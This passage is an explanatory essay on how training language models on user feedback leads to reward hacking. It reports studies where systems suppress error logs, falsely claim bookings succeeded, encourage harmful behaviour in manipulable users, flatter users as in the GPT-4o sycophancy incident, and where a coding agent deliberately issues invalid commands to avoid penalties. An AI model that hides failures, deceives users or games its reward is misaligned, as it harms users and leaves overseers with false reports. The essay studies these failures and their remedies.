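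- Deceptive inflation: the policy has a higher average E⁺ and a higher J_obs than the reference policy.
- Overjustification: the policy has a lower average E⁻ and a lower J, which means that it gives up true reward to make its good work visible.

Neither definition refers to the system's intentions. Lang and colleagues prove that if RLHF settles on a policy that is not truly the best, and the truly best policy does not maximise J_obs, then the learned policy shows at least one of these failures relative to the best one. This follows because J_obs equals J plus the average E⁺ minus the average E⁻. The learned policy has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the best policy, so its average E⁺ must be higher, its average E⁻ must be lower, or both.

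In the paper's main example, a system installs graphics drivers and can then try to install CUDA, a package that requires them. The system can suppress error messages, and the evaluator sees only the log.

| What happens | True total reward | Log |
|---|---|---|
| The system stops after the drivers | 1 | Drivers installed |
| CUDA fails and the system logs the error | −4 | Drivers installed, CUDA error |
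| CUDA fails and the system suppresses the error | −4 − r | Drivers installed |
| CUDA succeeds | 11 | Drivers and CUDA installed |

Here r is how much the evaluator dislikes a hidden failure. A log that mentions only the drivers could mean that the system stopped or that it hid a failure. If the evaluator puts the probability of a hidden failure at p_H, this log looks worth

(1 − p_H) × 1 + p_H × (−4 − r) = 1 − p_H(5 + r).

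A visible failure appears to have a reward of −4, so the system benefits from hiding it whenever p_H, the evaluator's probability that the resulting log conceals a failure, is below 5/(5 + r). With r = 1, the system benefits unless the evaluator is more than 83% sure that the log conceals a failure.

Suppose CUDA installs successfully half the time and p_H is 0.5. An attempt with normal logging is worth 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−4) = 3.5, and the evaluator values it correctly. An attempt with errors suppressed is worth 3, but the evaluator values it at 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−2) = 4.5. RLHF therefore favors suppressing errors, which is deceptive inflation with an average overestimate of 1.5.

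A suspicious evaluator causes the opposite problem. If CUDA succeeds only 10% of the time, the system should stop after installing the drivers, for a reward of 1. But with p_H at 0.9, the evaluator suspects a hidden failure and values stopping at 1 − 0.9 × 6 = −4.4. The evaluator correctly values an attempt with normal logging at −2.5. RLHF therefore trains the system to attempt an installation that will probably fail, because the attempt shows that nothing is hidden. This behavior, called overjustification, lowers the true reward by 3.5.

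Designers who know the evaluator's belief B can account for it when fitting the reward function to the evaluator's comparisons. The comparisons then determine G up to an added constant and an element of ker B ∩ im Γ, which Lang and colleagues call the ambiguity. This set contains the changes to G that some reward function could produce (im Γ) and that average to zero under the evaluator's belief for every possible record (ker B).

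Some ambiguity remains in the CUDA example because a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the system was suppressing errors. If the evaluator thinks the two cases are equally likely, the comparisons determine only their average value, which is 11. Values of 1 with normal logging and 21 with suppression would fit the feedback just as well as the true values of 11 and 11, and a learner that adopted them would suppress errors. In another example from the same paper, the system installs Python and then NumPy, a mathematics package, and a quiet success leaves the same log as stopping early. This ambiguity can be resolved because comparisons with other logs determine the value of stopping, which can then be used with the average to work out the value of a quiet success.

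Lang and colleagues tested both methods on four versions of these examples, using a simulated evaluator whose belief they knew exactly. The corrected method found the best policy in three versions, and ordinary RLHF found it in none. They attribute one of the three successes to luck, because their theory had predicted that some ambiguity would remain. They also prove that when there is no ambiguity, a small error in the assumed belief causes only a small error in G. Finding the evaluator's belief B is harder, since no one forms a belief about every detail of a complex computer system.

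When the phone line doesn't detect a caller's frustration, the system's record doesn't match what the caller feels. In Lang's installer example, the evaluator gives an honest opinion, but it is wrong because the evaluator lacks information that the system has. In both cases, training can raise the feedback without raising the true reward, but a better tone detector helps only in the first. If the phone line announces a refund that it failed to pay, the caller hangs up calm, the detector correctly registers calm, and the caller gives five stars in a survey.

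### Simulated users and targeted manipulation

A false announcement of this kind appeared in experiments by Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that Meta had already trained to be safe. In each round, the latest model talked to simulated users, who gave its responses a thumbs up or down, and the researchers trained it on these verdicts. The users were themselves language models, and conversations lasted one or two turns. The researchers wrote four kinds of conversation in which they expected trouble, with about 128,000 different openings:

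- In booking conversations, the booking tool always failed, and users could not see this. The model learned to say that it had made the booking, or to talk the user out of the trip.
- In therapy conversations, users wanted approval for harmful behaviour such as drug use, and the model learned to encourage it.
- In advice conversations, users were unsure whether to try something harmful. Those who did had a good experience and rated later responses higher, and the model learned to leave out the risks so that more of them would.
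- In political conversations, the model learned to agree with even extreme views.

The advice conversations are the clearest case of the model changing people, because it gained by altering what users did. In the booking conversations, the model exploited what users could not see, as in Lang's example. These behaviours appeared within a few rounds, and larger models from Google's Gemma-2 family developed them too.

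Williams and colleagues then made only some of the therapy users open to manipulation. Even when only 2% of users were, the model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encouraged harmful behaviour only with them. In one pair of conversations with almost identical openings, it changed its advice according to the user's character traits. The model scored the same as before training on standard tests for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and toxic language.

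The experiments used only simulated users, designed to reward bad behaviour, so they can't show how common such users are. Williams and colleagues themselves call the advice set-up unrealistic. But the experiments do show that, where these rewards exist, a model quickly learns to earn them through ordinary training, even if it had behaved almost perfectly beforehand.

### Evidence from live services

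Meta has tested this kind of training on real users. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, used the heart emoji that people can attach to a response from the company's chatbot. About 0.1% of responses receive one. The researchers trained a network to predict hearts and checked it against ten earlier versions of the chatbot that had not been trained to attract hearts. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with the hearts each version received. Users who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be active in their second week.

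This proxy was well validated by the usual standards. Han and colleagues then trained three models on helpfulness, safety and predicted hearts, varying only the weight given to predicted hearts, and tested each model on at least a million prompts.

| Weight on hearts | Hearts received | Helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
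| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often give a heart as they leave a conversation that went well, so in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The models learned to say goodbye, and the one with the highest weight sometimes did so turn after turn while the user was still typing. Both trained models also asked about half as many follow-up questions. This is mainly the selection route, because training exploited a link between goodbyes and hearts that was already in the data.

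The gain in hearts was real but small in absolute terms. The highest weight produced about 28 extra hearts per 100,000 responses. The gain was largest in role play, relationship support and companionship. The live test did not measure whether users were better off or came back more often.

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data and changed how the model used memory and recent information. The company believes that together these changes weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

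OpenAI released the update on April 24 and 25. Before the launch, automatic tests had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response. By Sunday, April 27, it had decided to change the model's instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

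One weakness of that check is that it judged the model partly by a signal used to train it, since OpenAI says its user trials look at thumbs-up and thumbs-down rates, among other measures. OpenAI's account gives no measurements and does not separate the effect of the thumbs data from that of the other changes. It is good evidence that the whole process failed, but weaker evidence about which part was responsible.

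*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, looking for those that could give users false beliefs or in which users handed over moral judgements or personal decisions. Severe potential for false beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations. In separate data from users who had rated their conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for any of these harms received thumbs up more often than the baseline. Some users who had sent messages written by the assistant later said they regretted it. People who rate conversations are not typical users, and the study did not train a model on the ratings, but the results suggest that such training would push a model in a harmful direction in these conversations.

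Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, found a weaker tendency in three public collections of human comparisons. People preferred the more agreeable response more often than the less agreeable one, by margins of 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. Much of this was harmless, since people often prefer agreement when the user is right. But when the user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, the margin was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena's public votes and −2.3 points in a collection designed to capture diverse values. The preference for agreement therefore depends a good deal on who gives the feedback and under what instructions.

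The same study found other sources of sycophancy. Placing a matching user profile before the question raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 points across 14 models, without further training. A small model trained with an automatic judge told to emphasise values such as empathy had a rate 3 points higher than one trained with a judge told to suppress them.

### When user signals help

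Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem*, considers it risky to include thumbs-up data at all. Cursor, the company behind the code-completion tool mentioned earlier, has had more encouraging results. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor trains its coding agent, Composer, on users' reactions and releases a new version as often as every five hours. In live comparisons, 2.28% more of the agent's edits stayed in users' code, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups.

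Composer also learned two ways to exploit its reward. The developers had been discarding examples in which it issued an invalid command. It learned to issue one deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail, because a missing reward was better than a bad one. The developers fixed this by counting such commands as failures. Composer then learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it didn't write. The developers noticed that it was making fewer edits and changed the reward.

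Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with among real users than in simulated tests, because people trying to get work done notice bad results. This is plausible for code, which the user can run, but less convincing for a failed booking the user can't see or flattery the user enjoys. An edit that stays in the code is still only a proxy, but it is better evidence of useful code than a heart reaction is of a useful conversation.

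### Remedies and their limits

The most common safeguard is the penalty mentioned earlier, which keeps the policy close to its starting point. If π₀ is the original policy, r̂ the learned reward and λ the strength of the penalty, the best policy under the penalty gives response y in context x a probability proportional to

π₀(y | x) exp(r̂(x, y) / λ).

Suppose a model is equally likely to validate a user's mistake or correct it, and people prefer the validating answer in 55% of comparisons. The Bradley–Terry model then gives that answer a reward advantage of log(0.55/0.45) ≈ 0.2. With a KL penalty of weight λ = 1, training raises the answer's probability from 50% to 55%. With λ = 0.1, the probability rises to 88%, so the model usually validates the mistake even though people only slightly prefer that answer. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses how this kind of training shifts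 a model towards endorsing false beliefs.

The penalty holds back good changes as much as bad ones. Han and colleagues used one in all their models, and it did not prevent the goodbyes. They found that trying several weights on the proxy and rejecting the highest was effective, although "bye" still became almost three times as common at the lower weight. The penalty also does little against targeting, because the formula applies to each context separately. The model therefore treats a manipulable user the same way whether such users are 2% of the population or all of it.

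Fresh audits directly address changes in how people express themselves. After the warning about rudeness, the phone line's designers could label a new sample of calls to measure the detector's current error rates. Correcting with those rates brings the figure back to 70%. Cursor collects new reactions every few hours, but this is not enough by itself, because the reactions are new readings of the proxy and may contain the same error.

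An audit must also be large enough to include the harm. A random sample of 100 conversations has a 13% chance of missing a group that makes up 2% of users. An auditor would need about 3,900 conversations to have a 95% chance of including even one of the severe kind that Sharma and colleagues found in 0.076% of cases. Looking where the policy has changed most or the proxy has risen most is more efficient than sampling at random. The auditor also needs to see more than the user did, such as the full record of a failed booking. Lang and colleagues suggest combining many cheap judgements based on partial records with a few expensive ones based on complete records.

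Williams and colleagues tried to automate this step by having GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often reduced the harm, but in the booking conversations the model stopped lying about bookings and learned to discourage users from booking instead, which the filter was worse at recognising. Mixing in standard safety examples had little effect on harmful behaviour, even when they made up 75% of the data. It did improve the model's scores on the standard tests, which made the remaining harm harder to detect.

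Several proxies are safer than one if they fail in different ways. The rudeness warning fools the tone detector, but it doesn't stop people from ringing back about an unsolved problem. The earlier script that threatened a 40-minute queue reduced callbacks, but it would probably have made callers sound more annoyed. Safety also depends on how the designers combine the signals. In a weighted sum, a large gain on one proxy can offset a loss on another, and OpenAI's experience shows that adding a signal can dilute the protective effect of an existing one. Han and colleagues propose rewarding hearts only when the helpfulness score is already high, which would allow a goodbye at the natural end of a conversation but not midway through.

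Designers can also keep one measure out of training, as Walker did with the final caller survey for the email system. A held-out survey becomes less independent each time designers use it to choose between policies, because they also select for its errors. The timing of the survey matters too, because someone who receives a false booking confirmation will be satisfied that evening but angry when they learn at the airport that they have no booking.

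If training may have changed the customers, the survey needs a comparison group. The designers can leave a random group of customers on the old policy for several months and then survey both groups, including anyone who no longer uses the service. On the phone line, that means ringing the 150 people who stopped calling as well as the 850 who still do.
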